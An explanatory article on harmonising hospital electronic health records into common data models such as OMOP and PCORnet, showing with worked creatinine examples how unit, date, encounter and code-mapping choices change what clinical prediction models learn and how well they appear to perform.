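# Harmonising electronic health records into common data models for multi-site machine learning, and how mapping choices affect the models

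## What a common data model does, and how a mapping choice reaches a model

An electronic health record (EHR) is the database in which a hospital or clinic records care, including visits, diagnoses, drugs, test results and notes. Hospitals buy different systems and set them up differently, so the same clinical fact is stored under different names, codes and units from one hospital to the next. These records must be converted into one form before anyone can train a machine-learning model on several hospitals' data or test whether a model trained in one hospital works in another. The usual way is to use a common data model (CDM), a shared set of tables, fields and permitted codes into which each site (a health system that holds its own records) converts its data. The conversion requires many small decisions, and some of them change what a model learns or how good it appears to be.

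Mapping a laboratory result takes more thought, but some of the work is only renaming. PCORnet, a US research network that covers more than 77 health systems, gives the example of a birth date that a clinic calls "Date_of_Birth", a health system calls "Birth_DT" and a registry calls "DOB".

### One creatinine test in two hospitals

Creatinine is a waste product of muscle that the kidneys clear from the blood, so a high level points to kidney damage. Suppose a patient has the same creatinine blood test at two hospitals. Hospital A reports the result in milligrams per decilitre, and Hospital B in micromoles per litre. The last column shows the row a model builder would want from both, using PCORnet's field names.

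| | Hospital A | Hospital B | Shared row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test | CREAT | Creatinine, plasma | LAB_LOINC: 2160-0 |
| Result | 1.4 | 124 | RESULT_NUM: 1.4 |
| Unit | mg/dL | µmol/L | RESULT_UNIT: mg/dL |
| Date | 03/05/2024 | 5 Mar 2024 | RESULT_DATE: 2024-03-05 |

An extract, transform, load (ETL) program does this by reading the source records, converting them and filling the common data model. For Hospital B it needs a conversion factor. LOINC's *2160-0 Creatinine [Mass/volume] in Serum or Plasma* places the test in a group labelled with creatinine's molar mass, 113.12 grams per mole. One mg/dL is 0.01 grams per litre, and 0.01 divided by 113.12 is 0.0000884 moles per litre, or 88.4 µmol/L. Dividing Hospital B's 124 µmol/L by 88.4 gives 1.4 mg/dL. Hospital B can also keep the original 124 and its unit in PCORnet's optional fields with the prefix RAW_.

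Neither PCORnet nor OMOP, the other main model here, guarantees that sites will produce the same row. PCORnet asks sites to pick the standard unit closest to their source data. OMOP recommends no unit for any particular test, according to HL7's *Definitions for the Measurement logical model*, a field-by-field guide from the body that sets standards for exchanging health data. Creatinine in moles per volume also has its own code, 14682-9, which Find-A-Code's *Creatinine* lists beside 2160-0. An ETL at Hospital B could therefore correctly produce a row with the code 14682-9, the value 124 and the unit µmol/L. Someone must still convert that value to 1.4 mg/dL before training, either in the ETL or later, when an analyst builds the model's inputs. Units can vary even within one database. Emory University's *Convention Adherence*, a public list of its departures from OMOP conventions, includes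 haemoglobin results whose unit may differ from row to row.

### The vocabularies

The code in the first line of the table comes from a vocabulary, a standard list of codes. Four vocabularies appear in nearly every conversion. ICD, the International Classification of Diseases, covers diagnoses. The World Health Organization produces it, and countries issue their own versions, such as ICD-10-CM in the United States. SNOMED CT is a much broader collection of clinical terms, with codes for findings and body structures as well as diseases. LOINC identifies laboratory tests and other measurements. Each LOINC code specifies several properties of a measurement. For example, 2160-0 stands for creatinine, as a mass concentration, at one point in time, in serum or plasma, reported as a number. RxNorm identifies drugs, at levels from the bare ingredient to a particular branded product.

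Vocabulary mapping assigns each local code to a code in the shared vocabulary, usually after the data have been recorded. PCORnet notes that at most health systems, laboratory results have no LOINC code when the lab generates them, and someone assigns one later.

Hospitals that use standard codes still have to map them if their standards differ. Anna Ostropolets gives the example of atrial fibrillation (an irregular heart rhythm) in a draft chapter on OMOP's vocabularies. It is 427.31 in the American ICD-9-CM, G573000 in the Read codes, D001281 in MeSH, 148203 in a vocabulary named CIEL and 49436004 in SNOMED CT. OMOP uses the SNOMED entry as the "standard concept" and maps the other four to it, so that one query finds the patients whichever code their doctors used.

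### Who built the common data models

Four models with different purposes account for much of the American work. According to *Common Data Models*, a guide from the US non-profit research organisation MITRE, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and partners created the Observational Medical Outcomes Partnership (OMOP) model in 2007 to study the effects of medical products. An open research community, Observational Health Data Sciences and Informatics (OHDSI), now runs it. The FDA built Sentinel to watch for harm from products already on the market, and its data come mainly from insurance claims. The Patient-Centered Outcomes Research Institute launched PCORnet in 2014 for clinical research on patients in ordinary care. PCORnet took its first tables from Sentinel's model but draws mostly on EHRs. *Centralized and Federated Models for the Analysis of Clinical Data* describes it as covering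 much the same clinical ground as OMOP with a simpler structure.

The oldest of them is i2b2, which Partners HealthCare (now Mass General Brigham) and Harvard Medical School developed in 2004 as open-source software for research on medical records. It stores every observation, such as a diagnosis or a blood test, in one large table. Each institution can keep its own codes, which makes i2b2 easy to adopt. But one i2b2 hospital can file creatinine under CREAT and another under a different code, so training a model on data from both still requires a mapping between their codes.

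Converting records to a common data model therefore does not make them compatible with those of a hospital that chose a different model. A federal project, ONC's *Common Data Model Harmonization*, developed mappings among these four models from 2017 to 2019. Even so, *Research informatics and the COVID-19 pandemic* found that the major models "do not readily interoperate" and that few institutions were willing to pay for full mappings between them.

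### Pooling the records, or leaving them where they are

Once records share a common form, researchers can use data from several sites in two ways. One is to copy all the records into one place. The largest American example is N3C, which began as the National COVID Cohort Collaborative and is now the National Clinical Cohort Collaborative. According to NCATS's *National Clinical Cohort Collaborative (N3C)*, more than 90 institutions worked with NCATS, a centre of the US National Institutes of Health, to build a central "enclave" where researchers analyse harmonised records. The April 2025 release held more than 23.5 million patient records, as reported in *Understanding Comorbidities in Hypermobile Ehlers-Danlos Syndrome*, a study that drew on them.

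N3C accepts data in any of four common data models and maps it all to OMOP. A creatinine result from a PCORnet hospital is therefore converted twice, first at the hospital and then at N3C, and either conversion can introduce an error.

Pooling makes quality control easier, since one team can look at every site's creatinine values on the same chart. *Sharing sensitive data in life sciences* lists this advantage along with simpler harmonisation and faster access, but warns that the sensitivity of health data can make a central store unworkable, especially across national borders. Pooling also creates a single point of failure. N3C shut down suddenly when the US Department of Health and Human Services ordered its agencies to consolidate their computing platforms. At NCATS's *N3C Community Forum* (2026) in January, staff explained that the shutdown was unrelated to performance and that they had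 backed up 80 terabytes of harmonised data. The platform reopened on 2 March 2026, as Case Western Reserve University's *N3C Platform has Officially Reopened* announced, and the slides for NCATS's *National Clinical Cohort Collaborative (N3C) Community Forum* (2026) in July list access to the COVID data as restored.

The alternative is to leave the records at each site and move the analysis. PCORnet works this way. Its coordinating centre sends out a query, each site runs it on its own converted tables, and only counts or summary statistics come back. Federated learning extends the idea to training. A coordinator sends the current model to every site, each site trains it for a while on its own patients and returns the new weights (the numbers that define the model), and the coordinator averages them, usually in proportion to the number of patients:

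w = (n₁/n) w₁ + (n₂/n) w₂ + …

Here w₁ is the weight from site 1, n₁ is its number of patients and n is the total. The coordinator sends the average back to the sites and the cycle repeats.

Federated learning depends even more heavily on the conversion because no patient rows leave the sites. Suppose Hospital A has 3,000 patients and finds a creatinine weight of 0.5 per mg/dL. Hospital B has 1,000 patients and the same underlying relationship, but it left its values in µmol/L, so its weight is 0.5 divided by 88.4, or about 0.0057. The average, weighted by patient count, is 0.376, which is a quarter too low for Hospital A and about 66 times too high for Hospital B. The coordinator receives only weights, so it has no creatinine column to check. A query for each site's median creatinine before training would reveal the mismatch.

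### How researchers judge a model

Most models in this field estimate a risk, such as the probability that a patient will develop kidney injury in the next two days. Ten imaginary patients are enough to show the main measures, though a real evaluation needs far more. Five are in group X and five in group Y, and two in each group later have the outcome. The numbers are the model's predicted risks.

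| | Had the outcome | Did not |
|---|---|---|
| Group X | 0.9, 0.7 | 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 |
| Group Y | 0.6, 0.3 | 0.5, 0.2, 0.1 |

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that the model ranks a random patient with the outcome above a random patient without it. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The table has four patients with the outcome and six without, giving 24 pairs. The model ranks 22 of them correctly (the patient with the outcome at 0.3 ranks below the patients without it at 0.4 and 0.5), so the AUROC is 22/24, or 0.92.

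Calibration is the agreement between predicted risks and observed outcome rates. Among patients with a predicted risk of 20%, for example, about 20% should have the outcome. With so few patients, only the crudest check is possible, which is to compare the sum of the predicted risks with the number of outcomes. The risks sum to 4.0 and four patients had the outcome, so the average predicted risk matches the observed rate.

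A model's calibration can get much worse without changing its AUROC, and a study that reports only AUROC would miss this. Halving every risk in the table leaves the ranking unchanged, so the AUROC is still 0.92, but the model now predicts two cases where there are four. If the hospital sends an alert for any risk of 0.6 or more, the alerts stop.

A subgroup audit measures the model's performance separately for groups such as those defined by race, ethnicity or sex. Here each group has two actual cases, but the predicted risks add up to 2.3 in group X and 1.7 in group Y. The model therefore overestimates risk in X and underestimates it in Y, and these errors cancel in the overall total. The AUROC is 1.0 within X and 0.83 within Y.

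Two fairness measures concern the model's alerts. Demographic parity requires the model to flag the same share of each group. With the cut-off at 0.6, it flags two of five patients in X and one of five in Y, so it fails. Equality of opportunity requires the model to flag the same share of the patients in each group *who have the outcome*. It fails this too, flagging two of two in X and one of two in Y. The measures often disagree. If a disease is really three times as common in X, a perfect model fails demographic parity, which is the usual objection to using that measure in medicine. Equality of opportunity avoids this problem but relies on the recorded outcome. If doctors at a hospital tend to miss the disease in group Y, the calculation leaves out the missed patients and the model looks fairer than it is.

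### Four routes from a mapping choice to a model

All of these measures compare predictions, outcomes and groups derived from converted records. A mapping choice can therefore affect a model or its evaluation in four ways: it can add or remove an input, shift an input's value, change the outcome label, or change the set of patients or the make-up of a subgroup. Hospital B's creatinine can illustrate all four.

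*An input appears or disappears.* When a site does not know the LOINC code for a test, PCORnet tells it to leave the code blank and keep the local name in a raw field. A program that selects rows by the code 2160-0 then finds no creatinine at Hospital B, although the laboratory tested everyone. It also finds none if B chose 14682-9, which is an accurate code for the test. The damage depends on how the analyst handles gaps. If the analyst fills them with the average from Hospital A, every patient at B gets the same creatinine value, and the model loses its best indicator of failing kidneys. If the model instead has an input for "no test done", it may have learned at A that untested patients are healthier, since doctors there test the patients they worry about, and it will lower its risk estimate for every patient at B. PCORnet expects the number of unmapped results to fall over time, so an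 input can also appear partway through a study with no change in anybody's care.

*An input's value shifts.* The row has the right code, but its value no longer means the same thing. Suppose a logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs and turns the sum into a probability, has a constant of −3 and a weight of 0.5 on creatinine in mg/dL. For a value of 1.4, the sum is −2.3 and the risk is 9%. If the source records the same result as 124 µmol/L and the ETL copies the number without converting it, the sum is 59 and the risk is practically 100%. An error that large is easy to catch, but smaller ones, such as losing a comparison sign, are harder. If a laboratory reports "<=200", PCORnet stores 200 in the numeric field and the sign in a separate field, RESULT_MODIFIER. OMOP also stores the sign separately, and HL7 warns analysts that it is rare enough to overlook. A model trained on the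 numeric field alone treats the upper limit of 200 as an exact measurement.

*The outcome label changes.* The outcome label comes from the same tables through a phenotype definition, the rule that decides from the records whether a patient has a condition. Doctors commonly diagnose acute kidney injury when creatinine rises by at least 0.3 mg/dL within 48 hours, or to 1.5 times its usual level. If the 0.3 threshold is applied to values that are actually in µmol/L, a rise from 80 to 81 counts as kidney injury, and a large share of patients with two tests are labelled as having it. The 1.5-times criterion is unaffected because the unit cancels out in a ratio. Two research groups with the same faulty data could therefore get very different labels, depending on which criterion they used. A model trained on the wrong labels learns the wrong target, and a sound model tested on them can look poor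 even if none of its inputs came from the faulty field.

*The set of patients or the make-up of a subgroup changes.* Many studies include only patients with at least one creatinine result, so if hospital B's results are unmapped, the whole hospital drops out. A partial loss is less obvious. PCORnet asks sites to include results from outside laboratories such as Quest "when available", so patients who have their blood drawn elsewhere enter the study at some sites and not at others. Mapping also affects subgroups. In the ten-patient example, if a different mapping of ethnicity moves one patient, who has the outcome and a predicted risk of 0.3, from group Y to group X, the model flags two of the three patients with the outcome in X and the only one in Y. Equality of opportunity still fails, but the disadvantaged group is now X instead of Y, even though no prediction has changed.

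One mapping decision can affect a model in several ways at once. An unmapped creatinine code removes an input, leaves patients without the label that depends on it, and may exclude them from the study. Comparing hospitals A and B is a poor way to isolate these effects, because the hospitals also differ in their patients, their doctors' habits and their equipment, any of which can lower a model's AUROC. It is cleaner to convert one hospital's records twice, changing only one mapping decision, and to train and test on both versions.

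## Placing visits, dates and measurements in the shared tables

A hospital that belongs to two research networks may convert the same records twice, once to PCORnet's model and once to OMOP. The two copies will differ even if every code is mapped correctly, because the models have different rules for where to store a fact and how much of the original to keep.

### Which table a fact goes into

PCORnet CDM 7.0, released in January 2025, sorts records mainly by the kind of source they came from, while OMOP sorts them by meaning. The table shows where some ordinary records end up.

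| What the hospital recorded | PCORnet table | OMOP table |
|---|---|---|
| Visit diagnosis I25.10 (narrowed heart arteries) | DIAGNOSIS | CONDITION_OCCURRENCE |
| Visit diagnosis Z01.818 (check-up before a procedure) | DIAGNOSIS | PROCEDURE_OCCURRENCE |
| Heart disease on the patient's problem list | CONDITION | CONDITION_OCCURRENCE |
| Drug that a doctor ordered | PRESCRIBING | DRUG_EXPOSURE |
| Drug that a pharmacy handed over | DISPENSING | DRUG_EXPOSURE |
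| Dose that a nurse gave | MED_ADMIN | DRUG_EXPOSURE |
| Creatinine result | LAB_RESULT_CM | MEASUREMENT |

PCORnet tells sites to keep their data close to the source records. They keep diagnoses in the coding system that was standard when the doctor recorded them, avoid derived variables, and can put the original value in an optional RAW_ field. Analysts have to know that evidence of heart disease may be in two tables, and that an order in PRESCRIBING does not mean the patient took the drug.

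In OMOP, the ETL first looks up the standard concept for a source code. Every concept has a domain, such as condition or procedure, which determines the table where the record is stored. The diagnosis code Z01.818 therefore goes in the procedure table. Hajagos uses this example in *A scalable framework for transforming multiple data sources to the OHDSI Common Data Model* to explain why these ETL programs are hard to write. One diagnosis table in the source feeds several tables in OMOP. If a model uses the number of diagnoses in the past year as an input, a patient whose only code was Z01.818 has a count of one in PCORnet and zero in OMOP. OMOP also stores drug orders, fills and doses together, so an analyst who ignores the field giving each row's type can count one course of a drug three times.

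Two OMOP hospitals can put the same kind of data in different tables, even though the concept should determine the table. Purmal, Matheny and colleagues (2025), in *Success and Challenges Querying OMOP-transformed EHR Data from Different Healthcare Organizations*, ran one query on the OMOP databases of the University of California, San Francisco and the city's veterans' hospital, for five patients whom both had treated. The query worked, finding 159 creatinine results at the veterans' hospital and 28 at the university. But the ETLs had put some of the same data elements in the measurement table at one site and the observation table at the other. The two sites also used different codes for doctors' specialties, so the team's query for specialist visits returned nothing from the university until they added its codes. Five patients are too few to show how common such mismatches are.

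Some duplicates are already in the source data. In Estonia the same diagnosis can appear in a hospital record, an insurance claim and a prescription, with no shared identifier to show that they describe one event. *Transforming Estonian health data to the Observational Medical Outcomes Partnership (OMOP) Common Data Model* keeps all the copies and records where each came from. This preserves the evidence, but any model input that counts diagnoses will be too high unless the analyst filters by origin.

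### When the schema has no place for a fact

openEHR is a standard that defines a detailed template for each kind of clinical fact. In *Bridging openEHR and OMOP*, Kohler, Boscá and colleagues (2026) mapped 198 of these templates to OMOP. Of the 2,289 elements in those templates, 87.2% had no field of their own in the OMOP table that received the main record.

Only four of the diagnosis template's 16 elements fit in OMOP's condition table: the disease name, start date, end date and status. Ten others, including severity, body site and how certain the doctor was, become separate rows in the observation table, and the comment becomes a note. Each of these 11 rows needs an entry in a linking table. OMOP has no place for the time at which a clinician first recognised the problem, so the ETL drops it.

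A model builder who reads only the condition table would therefore see "pneumonia" for both mild and severe cases. The severity may still be in the database, but a query has to follow the link to find it, and only the link for a diagnosis's cause has a standard code for its meaning.

The 87.2% overstates the practical loss because it counts template elements, many of which hospitals rarely fill in, and does not separate elements that OMOP can hold in a linked row from those it cannot hold at all. Missing concepts are more worrying for machine learning. Kohler and colleagues found no suitable OMOP concept for 25 of 291 main identifiers (8.59%), so those records get the code 0, "No matching concept". A program that creates one input per concept code would combine these unrelated facts into a single input.

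Missing fields can also remove patients, since OMOP requires a year of birth. *A Semantic Transformation Methodology for the Secondary Use of Observational Healthcare Data in Postmarketing Safety Studies* reports converting 95.66% of the 893,870 patients in a data warehouse, and a missing birth date was one reason the others were left out. The heart attack group lost only six of its 2,562 patients, about 0.2%, compared with more than 4% of the whole warehouse.

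How much data a conversion loses depends heavily on the source. *Transforming a Large-Scale Prostate Cancer Outcomes Dataset to the OMOP Common Data Model* reports finding an OMOP table for 78% of the dataset's fields. It contrasts this with three drug registries for high blood pressure in the lungs, where between 7% and 52% of records could not go into OMOP because they lacked information that OMOP's tables require.

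PCORnet has a flag for whether a diagnosis was present on admission, which separates pneumonia that a patient already had on arrival from pneumonia that began in hospital. HL7's *Common Data Models Harmonization FHIR IG*, which maps PCORnet's version 4 to the FHIR standard for exchanging health records, lists that flag as not mapped. Without the flag, a model meant to predict hospital-acquired pneumonia may train on cases that began before admission.

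### Converting PCORnet records to OMOP

In *Developing an ETL Tool for Converting the PCORnet CDM into the OMOP CDM*, Yu, Zong and colleagues (2022) tested a conversion on 1,000 random patients from the Mayo Clinic's PCORnet database. They moved the patients' data from 18 PCORnet tables into 12 OMOP tables and compared the two versions.

The row counts matched. The team measured information loss as the number of values without an OMOP concept divided by the number of original values. The loss was below 0.61% for the fields they mapped through OMOP's vocabulary, 2.84% for units, which they matched by comparing text, and 34.02% for specimens, which they mapped by hand. Some losses came from errors in the source, such as a diagnosis code of "****". Others came from differences in spelling. For example, the text matching failed to connect m[IU]/L in PCORnet with 10*-3.[iU]/L in OMOP, although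 they are the same unit. The team found no OMOP concept for specimens such as "BREAST_TUMOR".

The loss of specimen data matters most for results that have no LOINC code, because a LOINC code usually specifies the specimen already. Without a code, the specimen may be the only sign that a creatinine value came from urine.

Yu and colleagues also report a mapping accuracy of 100%. An expert found no errors in 50 random mappings per field, and the team counted the hand-made mappings as correct because experts had made them. Finding no errors in 50 checks is still consistent with a true error rate of up to about 6%. A correct mapping can also be too broad. The team searched the PCORnet and OMOP databases for COVID-19 cases and controls, using a definition that included J98.8, a diagnosis code for other respiratory disorders. The matching OMOP concept also covers J98.9 and J95.7, so the OMOP search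 picked up two extra "weak" cases. It also found four extra controls, because the team had searched for additional test results by text in PCORnet and by concept in OMOP. The two groups still overlapped by 99.3%.

Converting the same patients in two ways is the right kind of comparison, but the researchers compared only who was in each group and did not train a model on either version. The case was also favourable, because the sample came from one database that the clinic already maintained in PCORnet's format, and the team assumed that it had no quality problems. They mention that in an earlier study of theirs, identical queries gave different results under different common data models within one institution.

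Extracting data by separate routes can produce much larger differences. Marsolo, Louzao and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Use of the Fast Health Care Interoperability Resources (FHIR) Standard*, collected the same study variables for 40 patients at three sites, once from the PCORnet tables and once through FHIR. Agreement, measured with Cohen's kappa (0 is chance level, 1 is perfect), ranged from 0.01 to 0.76 for certain diagnoses, from 0.24 to 0.84 for laboratory results and from 0.1 to 0.87 for drugs. With only 40 patients, any single kappa is unstable, especially for a rare diagnosis, but a training set that mixed the two routes would contain differences unrelated to the patients.

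PEDSnet (2026), a network of American children's hospitals, avoids choosing between OMOP and PCORnet by using OMOP's structure and adding whatever PCORnet 7.0 requires. The hospitals therefore need to interpret their source records only once.

### One hospital stay, several encounters

Most clinical prediction models make predictions about a hospital stay, but an EHR has no single record of one. When a patient goes from the emergency department to a ward, PCORnet prefers two encounter records and tells sites never to merge them. If the source system has already combined the two, the site may give the combined record the type EI. The encounter type usually depends on billing rules, so a patient who spends a night in a hospital bed "under observation" is not an inpatient. A specialist's bedside visit can create another encounter if the site cannot attach it to the main record.

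Sites in N3C interpreted visits in many different ways. *Clinical encounter heterogeneity and methods for resolving in networked EHR data* (Leese, Anand and colleagues, 2022) examined data from 75 sites, all in OMOP format, and found that inpatient encounters varied widely in length and in the number of measurements attached to each. Leese's slides, *Visits & Macrovisits in N3C* (2023), give some of the causes. Some sites split a stay into a string of zero-day visits, and some coded the doctor's bill as a separate inpatient stay. Wrong or missing dates produced average stays of more than 1,000 days, and a few records placed ECMO, a machine that does the work of the heart and lungs, in a zero-day outpatient visit.

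Their remedy is the macrovisit, a longer visit that an algorithm builds after conversion by joining related encounters. *A Systematic Evaluation of Cohort Selection Criteria* (2026), a machine-learning study on N3C data, describes macrovisits as covering admissions, observation periods, emergency visits, long stays after outpatient procedures, and any outpatient or telehealth encounters that overlap with them. Merging reduced the variation between encounters, and a further step that identified true hospitalisations reduced it again. The reduction is encouraging, but a rule that merged too many encounters could also make sites look alike.

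Leaving the encounters unmerged also causes problems. According to EHRIntelligence, a trade publication, the researchers found that counting raw inpatient visits missed severe COVID-19 cases. They chose to merge encounters after conversion instead of asking hospitals to fix the source data, because studies need different definitions of a stay.

The definition affects a model through its time window. Suppose a model uses data from the first 48 hours to predict kidney injury later in the stay, and a patient has this record:

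| Time | Event | Creatinine, mg/dL |
|---|---|---|
| 10 March, 20:00 | Arrives in the emergency department | 1.0 |
| 11 March, 08:00 | Moves to a ward | 1.1 |
| 12 March, 22:00 | On the ward | 1.4 |

Creatinine rises by 0.3 within 38 hours on the ward, which meets the usual definition of kidney injury. If the analyst merges the two encounters, the 48-hour window closes at 20:00 on 12 March, two hours before the injury, so the model has to predict it. If the window starts with the ward record instead, it runs until 08:00 on 13 March. The inputs then include the creatinine of 1.4, which reveals the injury the model was supposed to predict, and exclude the emergency department result of 1.0. If the site splits stays by day, no encounter lasts 48 hours, and a study that requires a two-day stay excludes the patient.

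Merging rules must also specify how to treat gaps between encounters. *Patient Engagement as Measured by Inpatient Portal Use* studied a health system that often moved patients between its own facilities. The study could not distinguish these transfers from real discharges, so it joined encounters that were close together in time. This suits a study of continuous care but would harm a readmission model, because a patient who went home in the morning and came back that night would no longer count as readmitted.

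If the source has a reliable visit number, the ETL can use it to define visits. Kohler and colleagues group records by patient and visit number, then take the earliest start and the latest end. This avoids guesses about gaps between records, but one mistyped year can create a stay of 365 days.

### Dates that move an event across the admission

A database date needs a day, but hospital records sometimes give only the month. PCORnet tells sites to use the first of the month when the day is missing, and 1 January when the month is missing too. This rule is consistent and easy to program, but it can only move events earlier, which is the riskier direction for a prediction model.

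Suppose a patient admitted on 10 March has a stroke in hospital on 20 March. A later entry on the problem list gives the onset only as "March", and the ETL stores 1 March. A model that estimates stroke risk at admission uses everything dated before 10 March as history, so the outcome leaks into its inputs as a previous stroke. This makes previous stroke look like a strong predictor during testing, but in real use the entry does not exist yet when the model makes its prediction. A study that excludes patients with an earlier stroke would also wrongly drop this patient.

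The leak can be common. Of the 31 days in March, 22 fall on or after 10 March, so if strokes with an unknown day are spread evenly over the month, about 71% of them would move from after the admission to before it.

Using the middle of the month would not solve the problem. This patient's stroke would move to 15 March, correctly after the admission, but a stroke on 5 March would also move to 15 March, and real history would be missing from the model's inputs. When an incomplete date falls in the month of admission, it is safer to treat the order of the event and the admission as unknown and leave the event out of the inputs.

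An analyst needs to know which dates were incomplete and have been filled in. PCORnet's HARVEST table records whether each site's date fields contain imputed dates, and a site can keep the original text in a RAW_ field. But RAW_ fields are optional, so an analyst may know that a column contains imputed dates without knowing which ones. A rough check is to count the events dated the first of a month. About 3% (12 in 365) should fall there by chance, so a much higher share suggests that dates were imputed.

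Complete dates can cause the same leak. PCORnet's diagnosis table has both the admission date and the diagnosis date, and analysts may use either one. If they use the admission date, a pneumonia diagnosed on day ten appears on day zero. Laboratory results also have several dates. For a standing order, the order date can be months before the blood draw, and a sample taken at hour 47 may not have a result until hour 50. A model that predicts at hour 48 should use only results that were available by then.

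OMOP gives the analyst less to choose from. Kohler and colleagues found 35 columns that received more than one kind of source information in at least one of their mappings, and 21 of these held dates or times. After conversion, an analyst can't tell from such a column alone which event a timestamp refers to.

Privacy rules also bar some PCORnet sites from storing the real birth dates of patients over 89, and the specification suggests 1 January 1900 as a substitute. A patient given that date would appear to be 124 years old in March 2024. Capping age at 90 in every site's data before training removes the problem.

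### Units

Reading creatinine values in µmol/L as mg/dL creates false cases of kidney injury. An ordinary change from 80 to 85 µmol/L is a rise of less than 0.06 mg/dL, but when the units are misread it becomes a rise of 5 mg/dL, which passes the 0.3 mg/dL threshold.

The opposite mistake hides cases of kidney injury. Suppose a site's creatinine values are in mg/dL but labelled µmol/L, so the ETL divides them by 88.4. If a patient's kidneys fail and creatinine rises from 1.0 to 4.0 mg/dL, the converted data show a rise of only 0.03. No realistic patient at that site would meet the criterion of a 0.3 mg/dL rise, and a model trained on labels from that criterion would learn that kidney injury almost never happens.

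PCORnet asks sites to choose units from the standard UCUM list and to preserve their capitalization, because "Ms" means megasecond and "ms" means millisecond. Sites code a unit that is not on the list as "OT" (other) and keep the original in a RAW_ field. They may also use OT for units they have not mapped yet, so OT can include common units.

PCORnet forbids sites from filling in a missing unit based on the LOINC code, even when the code implies the type of unit, as 2160-0 implies mass per volume. Its coordinating centre checks whether a site chose the right LOINC code by comparing the code with the unit and the specimen. If the site had derived the unit from the code, the two would always agree, and comparing them could not reveal a wrong code.

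A missing unit can often be inferred from the values. In *Harmonizing units and values of quantitative data elements*, Bradwell, Wooldridge and colleagues (2022) built a method for this from N3C's pooled laboratory table. They had more than 3.1 billion records from 55 data partners and worked on 52 variables relevant to COVID-19. They chose one standard unit for each variable, converted the values to it and removed those outside an accepted range.

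When a partner supplied no units for a laboratory test, they compared its values with everyone else's using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. A cumulative distribution gives the share of values at or below each point. Suppose the pooled creatinine values are 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 mg/dL, and a site sends 62, 71, 80, 88 and 97 without a unit. If these are read as mg/dL, they all lie above the pooled values, and the gap is 1, the maximum. Dividing them by 88.4, which converts µmol/L to mg/dL, gives 0.70, 0.80, 0.90, 1.00 and 1.10 after rounding. The gap between the rounded values and the pooled values is 0, so the site was evidently using µmol/L.

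Bradwell and colleagues harmonised 88.1% of the values for concepts where no values were missing. Units were missing from 41% of contributors' records, and the method supplied one for 78.2% of those. These figures measure how much data became usable, but not how often the inferred unit was right or whether a model trained on the result was any better.

The method works best when the candidate units give very different values, as they do for creatinine. Pounds and kilograms differ only by a factor of 2.2, and a weight of 150 is plausible in either. The method also relies on a site's patients resembling those at the other sites. Children have lower creatinine than adults, so a children's hospital's units should not be inferred from pooled adult values. Finally, the method needs the pooled values, which a network that leaves records at each site does not have, although its coordinator could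 send out reference percentiles for each site to compare with its own.

The rest of a patient's record may help identify a measurement's unit when the numbers alone are ambiguous. Truveta (2026), a company that sells access to health-system data, trained a model on patient histories to predict the unit of a measurement. The company reports accuracy of 99% to 100% for most units of weight, height and temperature, but only 83% for metres.

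Bradwell and colleagues deleted values outside an accepted range, but PCORnet tells its sites to keep them. If the source records a creatinine of 124 mg/dL, the site should store 124 mg/dL, even though no patient has such a value. The network wants to see what each site's data look like and leaves researchers to exclude outliers in each analysis.

Keeping implausible values in the shared tables makes unit errors easier to find and correct. Suppose Hospital B mislabels all its µmol/L creatinine results as mg/dL and its ETL deletes everything above 30. Nearly all its creatinine values vanish, and the hospital appears to rarely test for kidney disease. If the values stay, a median of 80 mg/dL makes the error obvious, and dividing by 88.4 recovers every result. Sensible limits also depend on the research question. A body weight of 300 kg is probably an error in a general clinic but may be real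 in a study of obesity surgery. But if the values stay, each research team has to set its own limits, so two teams with identical data can train models on different patients.

PCORnet makes an exception for corrected laboratory results, for which sites keep only the latest value. Most studies would want that, but the model then trains on cleaner data than it will receive in use. If a laboratory reports a potassium of 7.0 at noon and corrects it to 4.0 at two o'clock, the training data contain only the 4.0, while a model running in the hospital at one o'clock would have received the 7.0.

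## Mapping diagnoses, drugs and laboratory tests to shared codes

A creatinine result with the right date and unit still cannot be used in a shared training set if its code exists at only one hospital. The ETL process has to translate that code into the shared vocabulary, along with tens of thousands of others for diagnoses, drugs and tests. Teams cannot check them all with equal care, so they usually work in a set order that reserves the slow manual steps for the codes that need them.

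### From local codes to a mapping table

The team begins by counting how often each source code appears, because some codes are far more common than others. Shi, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical methods to harmonize electronic health record data across healthcare systems*, studied about 74,000 diabetes patients at Kaiser Permanente Washington, an American health system. Their records contained 53,004 different codes, used almost 58 million times in total. Roughly half of the codes appeared fewer than ten times each, so together they made up less than half a percent of all uses. Mapping the most frequent codes first therefore covers nearly all the data early. The team should also identify the codes that the planned study depends on, however rare they are, because a code that appears only eight times may define the outcome.

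Official crosswalks are published tables that pair the codes of one vocabulary with those of another. They take little effort to apply. The OHDSI community's tables cover more than 130 source vocabularies, according to *Quantitatively assessing the impact of the quality of SNOMED CT subtype hierarchy*. However, the paired codes are not always equivalent. *Mapping ICD-10 and ICD-10-CM Codes to Phecodes* reports that in the 2009 US tables from ICD-10-CM to ICD-9-CM, more than 90% of the pairs were approximate.

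Crosswalks also help when information is recorded under an unexpected type of code. American clinics often bill injected drugs under procedure codes known as J codes. In *A Common Pipeline for Harmonizing Electronic Health Record Data for Translational Research*, Gronsbell, Panickan and colleagues (2025) recommend translating these to RxNorm, since otherwise the injections would be missing from a model's drug inputs.

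Some EHR software offers several codes for the same entry, one from each vocabulary. PCORnet keeps the system that was standard at the time, which is ICD-9 for diagnoses before October 2015, ICD-10 for later diagnoses, and SNOMED CT for problem lists. Sending one diagnosis under two codes would create a duplicate.

When no crosswalk covers a code, a program proposes candidates, usually by comparing the local description with those in the shared vocabulary. OHDSI's free tool for this is Usagi. Experts then accept, change or reject each candidate. The Israeli hospital network described in *Kineret* had laboratory professionals review its laboratory terms, since they are more likely than a programmer to know whether "CREAT U" is a urine test. PCORnet requires a similar expert check before a site assigns a LOINC code to a local test.

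Some codes have no acceptable match, and the team has to record them as unmapped. PCORnet sites leave the LOINC field blank, but an OMOP site can create its own concepts, with identifiers of two billion or more to avoid clashes with the official ones. *Migrating longitudinal African mental health data* describes doing this for local mental health terms. A custom concept keeps an unusual fact separate from other unmapped facts, which all share the code 0. But no other site uses that concept, so a model trained on several sites can learn its meaning only from the data of the site that created it.

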